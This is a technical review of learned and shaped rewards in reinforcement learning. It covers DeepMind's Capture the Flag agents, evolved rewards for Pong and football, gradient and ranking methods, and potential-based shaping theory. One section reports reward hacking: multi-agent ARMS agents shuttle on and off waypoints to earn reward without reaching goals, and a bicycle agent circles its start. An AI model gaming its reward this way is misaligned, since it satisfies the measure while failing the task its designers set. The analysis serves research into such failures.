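| Population with points | Other agents | Quake's points | One speed |
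| Learned reward | Other agents | Learned table | One speed |
| Full FTW | Other agents | Learned table | Two speeds |

The two-speed network had a part that updated at every step, a slower part that updated every 5 to 20 steps, and a memory that the agent could write to and read from. Jaderberg and colleagues designed the network to help the agent remember events and plan over longer periods.

In DeepMind's published ratings, the outcome-only agent stayed near random play, at about 500. Self-play with points levelled off below strong human players. Wan (2019) reported for the technology news site Synced that full FTW reached nearly 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. By the preprint's formula, a pair of FTW agents with a 300-point lead per player should beat a pair of strong humans about 97% of the time.

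Full FTW differs from self-play with points in its opponents, its reward, its network and the automatic tuning of its training settings. Only the comparison between "population with points" and "learned reward" isolates the reward, because those two versions are otherwise the same. On a test without opponents, the learned reward raised the average from 14 flags a match to 23, and the two-speed network raised it to 37.

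Even this comparison can't show how much learning the reward contributed. The version with Quake's points had nonzero rewards for six events and no penalties, while the version with a learned reward started with weights for all 13 events, five of them penalties. A fixed table with 13 weights of equal size might also have beaten Quake's points. None of the five versions used such a table, and none kept the final learned weights fixed from the start.

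In a 2017 paper, Jaderberg and colleagues found that, on a set of single-agent tasks, changing the settings during training worked better than using the final settings throughout. These settings included the learning rate but no rewards, so the result is only indirect evidence that changing the reward table helped.

Quake's points are also a rather weak baseline for a learned reward. The preprint describes them as "hand tuned reward shaping", but they are the game's default scores, which nobody had adjusted to produce strong agents. A designer who tested several sets of point values might have found a better one, though each test run would have needed a lot of compute.

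### Was the outcome-only agent handicapped?

The agent trained only on match outcomes failed, which is the main evidence that FTW needed an internal reward. But success was nearly impossible for that agent because its discount of 0.99 let it learn from the outcome only about the last few seconds of a match. Its failure doesn't show that the outcome would also have been useless with a discount of 0.9998.

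The outcome-only agent also trained without a population, so it played only against copies of itself, and the outer loop didn't tune its learning rate or other settings. A fairer test would have trained 30 outcome-only agents in a population and let the outer loop tune their discount along with their other settings.

Liu and colleagues tested something similar in their football game. One version of their agents received rewards only for scoring and conceding, and since the first goal ended a match, these rewards amounted to the match outcome. The outer loop tuned the discount, which rose during training. These agents learned to play, and tuning quickly improved them. Adding rewards for moving towards the ball and for moving it towards the goal made early learning much easier.

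This suggests that a higher discount could have helped in Capture the Flag, but it may not have been enough, because the football game was easier in two ways. Its matches lasted at most 45 seconds, or 900 steps, a fifth as many as in Capture the Flag. A clumsy player may also knock a ball into a goal by accident, whereas a capture requires a trip to the other base and back.

### Against human players

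Forty people with experience in first-person video games played in DeepMind's tournament. After two practice matches against Quake's scripted opponents, each played seven matches in randomly formed teams, with and against other people and agents. They didn't know which players were agents, and they couldn't talk to one another. The maps were new to everyone.

On average, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per match than a pair of FTW agents. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and their estimated chance of winning was then 5%. In a survey reported in DeepMind's 2019 announcement, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than their human teammates. In a separate study, two professional testers learned to beat the agents on one map.

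The agents had some physical advantages over human players. On average, they tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after first seeing it, while humans took 559. They succeeded in 80% of their attempts, compared with 48% for humans. Humans saw a sharper image, had finer control, and were better at long range. They made 17% of their successful tags from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

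To find out how much tagging accuracy mattered, the researchers cancelled some of the agents' successful tags without retraining the agents. At 40% accuracy, slightly below the human level, the agents still won 90% of their matches against scripted opponents of medium skill, compared with 100% at 80% accuracy.

DeepMind later trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Jaderberg and colleagues gave these results in 2019:

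| Human players | Matches won against delayed agents |
|---|---|
| Professional testers | 30% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Intermediate players | 12% |

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as humans did but picked up, captured and recovered more flags, so quick reactions were probably not the main reason for their success. The tournament is good evidence that the complete system worked, but full FTW had both a learned reward and a better network, so its wins over humans can't show which was responsible.

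### Stated limits and later systems

Jaderberg and colleagues name three limitations. The agents in a population tend to become alike, the credit assignment problem still makes training noisy, and population-based training is greedy, meaning it selects for whatever improves results soonest.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes how greedy selection in population-based training can give worse final results than a good learning-rate schedule set by hand. Such schedules often keep the rate high for much of training before lowering it. A reward table could suffer from the same problem. If a higher weight for defending made agents worse for 5,000 matches and better afterwards, other agents might replace them before the benefit appeared.

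A larger population reduces this risk. In the 2017 experiments, populations of 10 or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. FTW's population of 30 was within that range. However, the learning agents in the 2017 experiments did not play against each other, so the standard for success did not shift as they improved.

Liu and colleagues' 2019 football system kept the learned weights and gave each reward its own discount, which the outer loop also tuned. The discount for scoring rose over time, so agents took goals further in the future into account, while the discount for moving towards the ball fell. With separate discounts, the agents learned faster but ended up somewhat weaker against a fixed set of test opponents.

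The copying rule also changed. An agent could copy another only when its expected win rate against that agent fell below 47%. It took the stronger agent's network, but inherited each reward weight or setting with a probability of one half and otherwise kept its own. This made a good network less likely to spread its entire reward table through the population.

Other later systems still trained a population of agents but relied less on learned rewards. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained players with realistic human bodies. These players had to learn to run and turn before they could play. They first imitated recordings of human movement, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played full matches in a population. Imitation and drills thus provided much of the early guidance that FTW got from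 its reward table.

In its 2019 announcement, DeepMind said that ideas from the Capture the Flag work contributed to AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. It named only one of those ideas, training a population of agents together, and did not mention learned rewards in that context.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a system that trained a population of teams with hand-written rewards. Its designers used different rewards to produce different styles of play, such as pressing opponents or defending, then kept the best team from each training run and used this collection as the starting point for further training. But when the population included the game's built-in scripted team, the trained agents settled on one fixed strategy whatever the reward. The designers also didn't expect the early teams to be strong, because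 they considered it extremely hard and expensive to tune a reward for sophisticated football.

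## What other methods learn a dense reward from sparse results?

The Capture the Flag agents' rewards evolved through random changes, with the changes found in winning agents being kept. Researchers have also used calculus to work out which change to a reward would improve results, and have fitted rewards to rankings of recorded play.

| Family | What goes in | What the outer loop updates | What comes out | Where it breaks |
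|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Events chosen by the designer, plus results | A short list of weights | A value for each event | When there are many weights, or when a good reward starts slowly |
| Gradients through learning | Recorded play and its true reward | A reward network | A value for each situation and action | When true rewards are so rare that the gradient is almost zero |
| Ranking | Pairs of recorded stretches of play, with scores | A reward network | A value for each situation and action | When the scores favour the wrong behaviour, or all the play is alike |

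### Evolving rewards for Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) searched for rewards that would teach an agent to win points, to lose them, or to keep rallies going. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each reward assigned 0 or 1 to each region, so there were eight possible rewards. At every step, the agent received the value for the region the ball was in. The reward 110, for example, gave the agent 1 whenever the ball was behind the opponent's paddle or between the paddles.

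The search began with three random rewards and trained a separate agent on each. After every million steps of training, it tested the agents for 100,000 steps, dropped the worst reward for each of the three aims and added untried ones. The rewards left at the end were 100 for the aim of winning, 000 for losing and 110 for long rallies.

Muszyński and colleagues also trained agents on all eight rewards without dropping any, and on a standard reward that paid 1 only at the moment the agent scored. These are averages over eight tests:

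| Reward | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| 110 | 180 | 370 | 187 |
| 010 | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| 000 | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| Standard (scoring only) | 361 | 560 | 112 |
| None (random moves) | 64 | 981 | 96 |

The rewards 010 and 110 gave equally long rallies, but the agent trained with 110 won twice as many points. A designer who wanted long rallies would probably have chosen 010. The choice of 000 for losing is less informative, because 000 never gives any reward and so its agent had nothing to learn from. Several other rewards also produced agents that lost just as often.

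Which reward did better depends on whether winning is measured by points scored or by margin. The search counted points scored and ignored points conceded. In the last test, the agent trained on 100 won 505 points and lost 385, a margin of 120, while the agent trained on the standard reward won 482 and lost 289, a margin of 193. A longer search would not have fixed this, because it would still have optimised points scored instead of margin.

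Evolution can discard a good candidate because of one bad test. The agent trained on the standard reward won no points after 3 million steps, when it was keeping its paddle near the bottom of the screen, but after 7 million steps it won 577, more than any other agent in any test. Muszyński and colleagues calculate that the bad test would have kept the standard reward out of the final round 39% of the time.

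Muszyński and colleagues tried all eight rewards, which took 72 million training steps. This wouldn't be practical with 20 regions, which would give more than a million rewards. They also don't report repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Evolving rewards for football

Liu and colleagues gave their 2019 football agents four evolving rewards. None rewarded passing, but the agents learned to pass. In one test, a player had the ball, with two opponents in front of it and a teammate to one side. After 5 billion training steps, the agents made 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, they made 76 and 56 passes, respectively.

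This is encouraging for simple rewards because the designers did not have to describe teamwork. But, as in Capture the Flag, the researchers don't report a run with the same rewards at fixed weights, so the passing may have come more from improving opponents than from adjusting the weights.

In their 2021 game with humanoid players, Liu and colleagues added rewards meant to encourage coordinated play. The agents did worse overall, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. The researchers suggest that a population of 16 was too small to tune the larger set of weights. Adding rewards gives evolution more options but also makes each match result less informative about any single weight.

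Evolution also depends on ranking the agents correctly, and the Elo ratings used in Liu and colleagues' 2019 study can mislead. In a tournament among ten trained teams, team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo rated B highest and predicted that it would beat A 62% of the time. An outer loop that used these ratings would have copied B's rewards even though A did better when the two played each other.

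### Calculating how a reward affects learning

Policy training already uses gradients, which measure how much a result changes when each number in a network changes slightly. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) added one step to this calculation so that it also covers the numbers in the reward.

Let θ be the policy's weights and η the reward's weights. The inner loop updates the policy with

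θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the training return with respect to θ),

where α is the learning rate. The training return adds the internal reward, multiplied by a constant λ, to the true reward. The outer loop cares only about J, the true return of the updated policy. A change in η affects J only through θ′, so by the chain rule

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη.

For an action a taken in state s at step t, the two factors are approximately

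dθ′/dη = αλ × (∇r₀ + γ∇r₁ + γ²∇r₂ + …) × ∇log π(a|s)

dJ/dθ′ = G × ∇log π′(a|s)

- ∇r₀, ∇r₁ and so on are the gradients of the internal reward with respect to η, at step t and the steps after it.
- ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the policy's weights to make the action more likely. π′ is the updated policy.
- G is the true return from step t onwards.

The true reward and the old weights θ do not depend on η, so they drop out of dθ′/dη.

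As a small example of the calculation, suppose an agent can either fetch the flag or wait. It wins 60% of matches if it fetches and 40% if it waits. Its policy has one weight, θ, and it fetches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% at θ = 0. For simplicity, it trains only on an internal reward of η for fetching. η starts at 0, and α is 1.

At θ = 0, a small increase in θ raises the probability of fetching by 0.25 times that amount. The policy update is therefore 0.25η, and dθ′/dη = 0.25. Raising the probability of fetching raises the chance of winning by 0.2 times as much, so dJ/dθ′ = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The product of the two derivatives is 0.0125, so setting η to 1 should raise the chance of winning by about 1.25 percentage points after one update (the exact figure is 1.24). Because the gradient is positive, the outer loop raises η. If fetching made the agent lose, the gradient would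 be negative and the reward would become a penalty, a change that mutation in Capture the Flag could not make.

### What these gradients cost and miss

The factor dJ/dθ′ contains the true return G. If an agent never wins, G is zero and the reward's weights don't change. If it wins rarely, the outer loop has the same noisy credit assignment problem that the internal reward was supposed to solve. Evolution avoids part of this problem because it uses only the number of wins and doesn't require assigning credit to individual steps.

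Zheng and colleagues tested their method on 15 Atari games in which a standard agent already performed well and the score changed during play, so they did not test the hardest cases. Adding the learned reward improved results in most of the games. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, since they tried several values for two of its settings and reported the best results, while the standard agent kept its usual settings.

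Strictly, dJ/dθ′ requires a new episode with the updated policy, but Zheng and colleagues save time by reusing the episode from before the update. They weight each action by its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one, so an action whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.56 gets a weight of 1.12. This corrects for the change in action probabilities but not for the different states the updated policy would have reached, so some bias remains.

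The calculation also covers only the next update. A reward that teaches exploration may take thousands of updates to improve results, and this gradient would miss most of that benefit. The same group's 2019 work on rewards learned over many lifetimes addressed this by scoring long periods of learning.

Looking further ahead takes more computation. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, copy a base policy, train each copy on a different fixed internal reward, and use the copies' true returns to improve the base policy. They carry the gradient back through five policy updates, and each update adds a matrix of second derivatives to the calculation. For a policy with a million weights, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, so large networks need some shortcut.

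Cho and Tran acknowledge that their gradient is biased, but report better results than rival methods in sparse-reward tasks. They prove that the ordinary policy gradient shrinks to zero as rewards become sparser. Their method avoids this only if at least one internal reward leads a copy to the true reward.

A different line of work assumes that the inner loop has finished training. A leader agent changes the conditions that a follower agent faces, and the follower learns its best response. The hypergradient is the gradient of the leader's result, including the effect of the follower's new response. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) compares five earlier methods. All five require the follower's reward to be known. One also requires second derivatives, and two require repeated visits to the same state.

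Designers know the rewards of agents they train, but not those of an outside opponent. They could estimate an opponent's reward from its behaviour, but many rewards explain the same behaviour. Some differ only by potential-based shaping, which can shift the estimated value of every state without changing what the opponent does. The hypergradient uses those values, so it is wrong even when the estimated reward predicts the opponent's behaviour perfectly. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the leader can cancel this error by combining estimates from sufficiently varied conditions. In their experiments, this method performed about as well as one given the true reward.

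### Separate rewards for teammates

A team reward adds another credit problem, because a player may receive it for something a teammate did. LIIR, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each team member its own learned reward. As Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, player i trains on

(team reward + λ × player i's internal reward),

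summed over time with the usual discount. The outer loop adjusts the internal rewards to raise the team's return. It does this with a central critic, a value function that sees information from the whole team during training. Two players can then receive different rewards in the same match even though they share its result.

LIIR has done poorly as a baseline in later studies. Wu and colleagues tested it on a foraging game and on small StarCraft battles. It failed in the foraging game and trailed several other methods in battles with sparse rewards. Even with dense rewards, it did poorly in one battle that most methods won almost every time. Wu and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may have tuned LIIR less carefully. But the results fit the weakness of the gradient, since LIIR's outer loop also needs the team to earn some reward before it can learn which internal rewards help.

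Wu and colleagues' own method, LIGHT, also gives each player its own reward, but it does not adjust that reward according to results. It starts with simple rules that the researchers select from decision trees fitted to recorded play. One rule makes a soldier with less than 15 health favour moving over attacking. The internal reward is the negative distance between the rule's preferences and the player's own. If a rule puts 0.8 on moving and 0.2 on attacking, while the player puts 0.3 and 0.7, the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²) and the reward is about −0.71. (The full method first transforms both sets of preferences.)

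LIGHT beat the other methods in all the sparse-reward StarCraft battles, and it did worse when the researchers replaced its rules with random preferences, so the rules helped. But they also add a risk, because LIGHT keeps rewarding the agent for following a bad rule, whereas LIIR's outer loop could in principle reduce a reward that made the team lose. The "sparse" rewards were also less sparse than a win-or-loss reward, because the team received 10 points for each enemy killed, lost 5 for each ally killed, and received 200 for a win.

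*LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) replaces the gradient with another learning agent, which decides when to give the team internal rewards. This agent's objective combines the team's return with a bonus for new combinations of states and actions, minus a small penalty each time it switches the rewards on. The penalty encourages it to add rewards only where they help.

Agents can also learn to reward one another. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each agent learns how to reward the others by calculating how the rewards it gives will change what they learn. The calculation uses the chain rule to trace how one agent's reward function affects another's policy update.

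### Fitting a reward to rankings

Ranking methods do not calculate how a reward will affect learning. They record stretches of play, compare them by the sparse reward, and train a network to give a higher total to the better one. If R(A) and R(B) are the network's reward totals for stretches A and B, the network's probability that A is better is

P(A beats B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

When A's true score is higher, the loss is −ln P(A beats B). Suppose A earned 0.03 from the environment and B earned 0.01, but the network gives A a total of 0.2 and B 0.5. Then P is 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. Training raises the network's rewards along A and lowers those along B. If the totals swap, P rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.55. Only the order of the true scores matters, so the loss would be the same if A had earned 100.

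In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) applied this to teams of 8, 16 and 32 agents. Their method alternates between training the policy on the learned reward and updating the reward with new pairs of 16-step stretches. The learned reward completely replaces the environment's reward. All agents share one policy network and one reward network, and each agent's reward depends only on its own observation and action. (The published formula for P swaps A and B, which would reward worse play, but this is presumably a misprint.) Abboud and Gal chose this approach partly because of a theorem about when such a reward preserves the game's Nash equilibria.

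The agents moved around a 20 by 20 grid with obstacles in 30% of the cells. Each agent had to reach a goal without colliding with others, and then received a new goal. A planner marked waypoints along a route, and the agent received a reward of 0.01 for each waypoint it reached. To make this reward sparse, the researchers accumulated it and gave the agent the total every 10, 20 or 30 steps.

They compared ARMS with the delayed reward alone and with hand-made shaping that paid agents for getting closer to their goals. The table shows the total waypoint reward in training for one of the two learning algorithms they tested, averaged over ten runs:

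| Agents | Delay in steps | Delayed reward only | Hand-made shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS had the highest total in every row, and its relative lead over the other methods was largest at the longest delay. It gave no advantage when rewards were immediate. The hand-made shaping may have been a weak baseline because it ignored obstacles when measuring distance, and in a grid full of walls an agent often has to move away from its goal to reach it.

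The result at a delay of 30 steps is surprising, because about half of the 16-step stretches would contain no reward. Others would get credit for steps outside them. If a reward arrives on the first step of a stretch, for example, all but one of the steps that earned it came earlier. Presumably the errors averaged out over many pairs, much as they do when an agent learns from wins and losses.

### The agents that went back and forth

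The high totals hid a serious failure. An agent could step onto a waypoint, step off and step back on, earning 0.01 on half of its steps without getting anywhere. Abboud and Gal found that the ARMS agents in the table above almost never reached their goals. They then raised the exploration coefficient, which controls how strongly training encourages varied actions, from 0.023 to 0.35. Multiplying their published rates by the 256 steps of an episode gives the number of goals that the whole team reached:

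| Learning algorithm | Agents | Goals at 0.023 | Goals at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 8 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| IPPO | 16 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| IPPO | 32 | 2.6 | 30.2 |
| MAPPO | 8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| MAPPO | 16 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| MAPPO | 32 | 1.3 | 29.7 |

IPPO trains each agent with its own value estimates, while MAPPO uses a central critic. Even with more exploration, teams typically reached at most about one goal per agent per episode, and eight agents with MAPPO barely improved.

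This is reward hacking, but the original mistake was in the environment's reward. Moving back and forth earned waypoint rewards, so the ranking correctly placed it above standing still. The learned reward then encouraged more of it, and the next batch of recorded play contained little else. Steady travel could earn up to 0.16 in a 16-step stretch, compared with 0.08 for moving back and forth, so the ranking would favour travel, but only once the agents had travelled often enough for it to appear in the recordings.

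Abboud and Gal report that the total reward could fall as exploration increased, even though the agents reached more goals. A designer who watched only the reward would then have picked the setting that reached fewer goals. Abboud and Gal give the number of goals reached only for ARMS, so the experiments don't show whether it reached more than the other methods.

They also tested agents trained with more exploration on 50 new maps. With 32 agents and IPPO, agents collided 4.3 times per step under ARMS, compared with 6.6 under hand-made shaping and 7.8 under the delayed reward alone. ARMS agents also generally earned waypoint rewards faster. These results suggest better coordination, although agents that go back and forth in their own corner would also avoid collisions and earn rewards.

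In one published example, the learned reward totals 0.20 along a short route and 0.22 along a longer one. The longer route therefore earns more, although the example is captioned as evidence that shorter routes do.

### Rankings from a language model

A language model can rank play before the agents have earned any reward. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, asked language models to compare pairs of game states from each agent's point of view. They then trained a network on the answers to score states, using the same kind of loss as ARMS. Each agent's reward was the change in its score from one step to the next.

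The team's own rewards helped the researchers describe the task to the language model, but they did not correct the learned reward afterwards. Lin and colleagues tested three cooperative tasks, with three training runs for each method:

| Task | State pairs ranked | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents press two switches to open a door | 4,400 | 250,000 |
| One agent clears rubble so that another can reach victims | 4,000 | 210,000 |
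| Five pistons push a ball to the left | 1,000 | 18,000 |

With good rankings, the agents reached the best possible return within these limits, while agents trained on the team reward learned more slowly or failed. Two standard methods for dividing up a team reward needed a few hundred thousand more steps before they began to learn quickly. Lin and colleagues also found that LIIR was similarly slow.

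Ranking errors mattered most in the switches task. Rankings from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did not produce a useful policy there, but they worked well in the other two tasks. GPT-4o did well with the switches and slightly worse with the pistons, apparently because it made errors about the physics. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

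Asking the model about each pair of states several times also helps. To test this, the researchers took rankings from a hand-written rule and flipped some at random. With 70% of answers correct, one answer per pair failed to train the agents in the switch task, while four per pair produced some useful policies. If the errors are independent, four such answers have a wrong majority only 8% of the time and are tied 26% of the time. A tie pulls the two states towards the same score, so the agent receives almost no reward for moving between them, which is much less harmful than a reward for moving in the wrong direction. Repeated questions only help when the answers are inconsistent, because a model that misunderstands the task may give the same wrong answer each time.

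### Competitive and cooperative tests

Most recent work on learned rewards uses cooperative tasks, and several of the studies have no opponents at all.

| Study | Setting | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| Muszyński and colleagues | Competitive | One Pong opponent, which apparently did not learn |
| Liu and colleagues, both football studies | Competitive between teams | Learning teammates and opponents |
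| Zheng and colleagues, 2018 | Single agent | No other learners |
| Wu and colleagues | Cooperative | Learning teammates, with scripted enemies in StarCraft |
| Mguni and colleagues | Cooperative | Learning teammates |
| Abboud and Gal | Cooperative | Other learning agents on the same map |
| Lin and colleagues | Cooperative | Learning teammates |

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations*, evolved internal rewards for social dilemmas, games like the prisoner's dilemma that mix cooperation and competition. Their agents learned to cooperate when selection acted at more than one level.

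Ranking would probably need changes to work in a competitive game. Suppose a team plays carelessly and wins 5–0 against beginners, then defends well and loses 2–1 to experts. Ranking by results would put the careless match first and train the reward network to give careless play a higher reward. Elo ratings account for opponents' strength, but ARMS compares raw scores. A competitive version could compare only matches against the same opponent, or rank each match by how much better the result was than the ratings predicted.

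## When does a dense reward leave the best strategies unchanged?

Most of these methods do not guarantee that the policy earning the most internal reward also wins the most. In a well-known failure from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, since it was rewarded for half of each lap and not penalised for the rest.

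Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. On each step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent receives the true reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's own discount. Their theorem says that the optimal policies with this addition are exactly the optimal policies without it, however badly the designer chose the potentials. If the potential rises towards the goal, the bicycle loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

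### The proof

Suppose a match passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state except the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the last state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence the starting state s₀, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change. In a game that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

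The proof also shows that the gaps in return between policies stay the same. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.1 short of the best true return, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

The row of five cells with a small prize at one end and a large prize at the other makes a good test. Rewards of 2 for cell A and 3 for cell B helped an agent that looked one move ahead, but trapped a far-sighted agent in B. Suppose 2 and 3 are now potentials, all other cells have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9:

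| Move | True reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to small prize | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Start to A | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 | −0.3 |
| B to large prize | 10 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 7 |

The short-sighted agent still goes to A, then B, then the large prize, and the far-sighted agent now does too. Its return from that route is 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 7 = 8.1, the same as under the true reward. If it stayed in B forever, the repeated losses of 0.3 would cancel its earlier gains, for a return of 0.

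### The final state

The cancellation leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), so a nonzero potential in a final state can act as an extra prize. If the small-prize cell had a potential of 10, moving there would give a return of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the far-sighted agent would choose it over the large prize, which gives 8.1.

In Capture the Flag, a designer might give a potential of 1 to every state in which the agent carries the flag. If the potential were still 1 when time ran out, the agent would gain by grabbing a flag in the closing seconds, too late to bring it home. Setting the final potential to zero removes this gain because the last step subtracts the 1. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits the zero-final-potential condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ and describes it as the only condition potentials must meet in episodes of finite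 length.

### Several players

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the theorem to games with any number of players. If all players but one keep their policies fixed, the added rewards shift the remaining player's return by the same constant whatever it does, so its best responses stay the same. Since this holds for each player, the game's Nash equilibria also stay the same.

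Each player can have its own potential or none. The added rewards may stop a zero-sum game from adding up to zero, but they leave the best strategies unchanged because they shift each player's return only by a constant. Garrido-Merchán notes that each potential must depend on the state and not on the other players' actions.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved the same result and also its converse, that an added reward of any other form changes the equilibria in some game. They proved the converse by constructing such a game from two routes between the same two states. Suppose the added reward is 2 higher on a detour than on the direct route, while the true reward is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The player should go direct, but the added reward makes the detour better by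 1.

The converse establishes only that the best strategies change in at least one game. Other changes to the reward can be harmless in a particular game, and doubling every reward is harmless in every game. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

### Why a table of event weights fails the test

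The Capture the Flag agents' table of event weights does not have the potential form. Suppose a red player picks up blue's flag, and a blue player tags the carrier and touches the dropped flag to return it. Once everyone is back in position, nothing has changed except the clock. The two players have received these rewards, where ε is the common size of the weights that an agent apparently started with:

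| Event | Red, Quake's points | Blue, Quake's points | Red, first learned table | Blue, first learned table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red picks up the flag | 1 | 0 | +ε | −ε |
| Blue tags the carrier | 0 | 2 | −ε | +ε |
| Blue returns the flag | 0 | 1 | −ε | +ε |
| Total | 1 | 3 | −ε | +ε |

Without discounting, a potential pays exactly nothing around a cycle like this, because the cycle ends in the state where it began. Quake's points pay both players for it. The first learned table pays blue, which gives a blue agent some reason to let an attacker reach the flag and then stop it, instead of keeping the attacker out. (Discounting weakens that reason if blue takes long to respond.)

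Evolution could not have turned the table into a potential. When a player tags an opponent who has no flag, the opponent reappears at its base and can walk back to where it was. A potential would give no total reward for this round trip, so the weight for such a tag would have to be zero. Mutation could shrink a positive weight but could not make it zero. Letting the potential depend on time doesn't help, because two routes to the same state at the same moment would still have to give the same total reward, and a route with an extra tag gives more.

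Rewarding only the first pick-up would prevent repeated rewards, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which strategy earns the most reward.

A table can also reward the wrong style of play without any deliberate cycling. Consider two ways of playing a match under Quake's default points, counting only one player's own events and only tags on opponents without the flag:

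| Event | Points each | Fighter | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Pick-ups | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Captures | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total points** | | **36** | **32** |

If the teammate captures nothing and the opponents capture two flags, the fighter loses 1–2 and the runner wins 4–2. Training on points would still favour the fighter. Raising the reward for a capture from 6 to 8 puts the runner ahead by 40 points to 38, but five more tags would put the fighter back in the lead. If potential-based shaping were added to the match outcome instead, both styles would collect the same total from the shaping, and only the match result would separate them.

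Jaderberg and colleagues, however, replaced the match outcome in the inner loop with their event rewards instead of adding the two together. A potential-based reward used this way would not favour any policy in the long run, since every policy would earn the same total, −Φ(s₀). A reward that replaces the outcome has to favour some policies over others, so it needs some other connection to winning.

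### Rewards that put every trajectory in the same order

Abboud and Gal motivate ARMS, their ranking method, with an earlier theorem by Memarian and colleagues that does allow a learned reward to replace the original. Two rewards are "total-order equivalent" if they put all possible trajectories (complete records of an episode) in the same order by return. The theorem shows that such rewards have the same optimal policies in a deterministic environment, where the same actions in the same state always have the same result.

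Abboud and Gal apply this result to one agent at a time, with the other players' policies held fixed. If the two rewards rank that agent's trajectories in the same order, its best responses are the same under both. If this holds for every agent, whatever fixed policies the others follow, the Nash equilibria are the same too.

The result depends on determinism, because an agent in a deterministic environment in effect chooses one trajectory and only needs to know which is best. When outcomes are random, it also matters how much better one trajectory is than another. Suppose a win, a draw and a loss have true scores of 1, 0 and −1 and internal totals of 1, −0.5 and −1, so both rank the outcomes in the same order. A gamble that wins 45% of the time and loses 55% of the time averages −0.1 under both. A certain draw is therefore better than the gamble by the true score but worse by the internal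 total.

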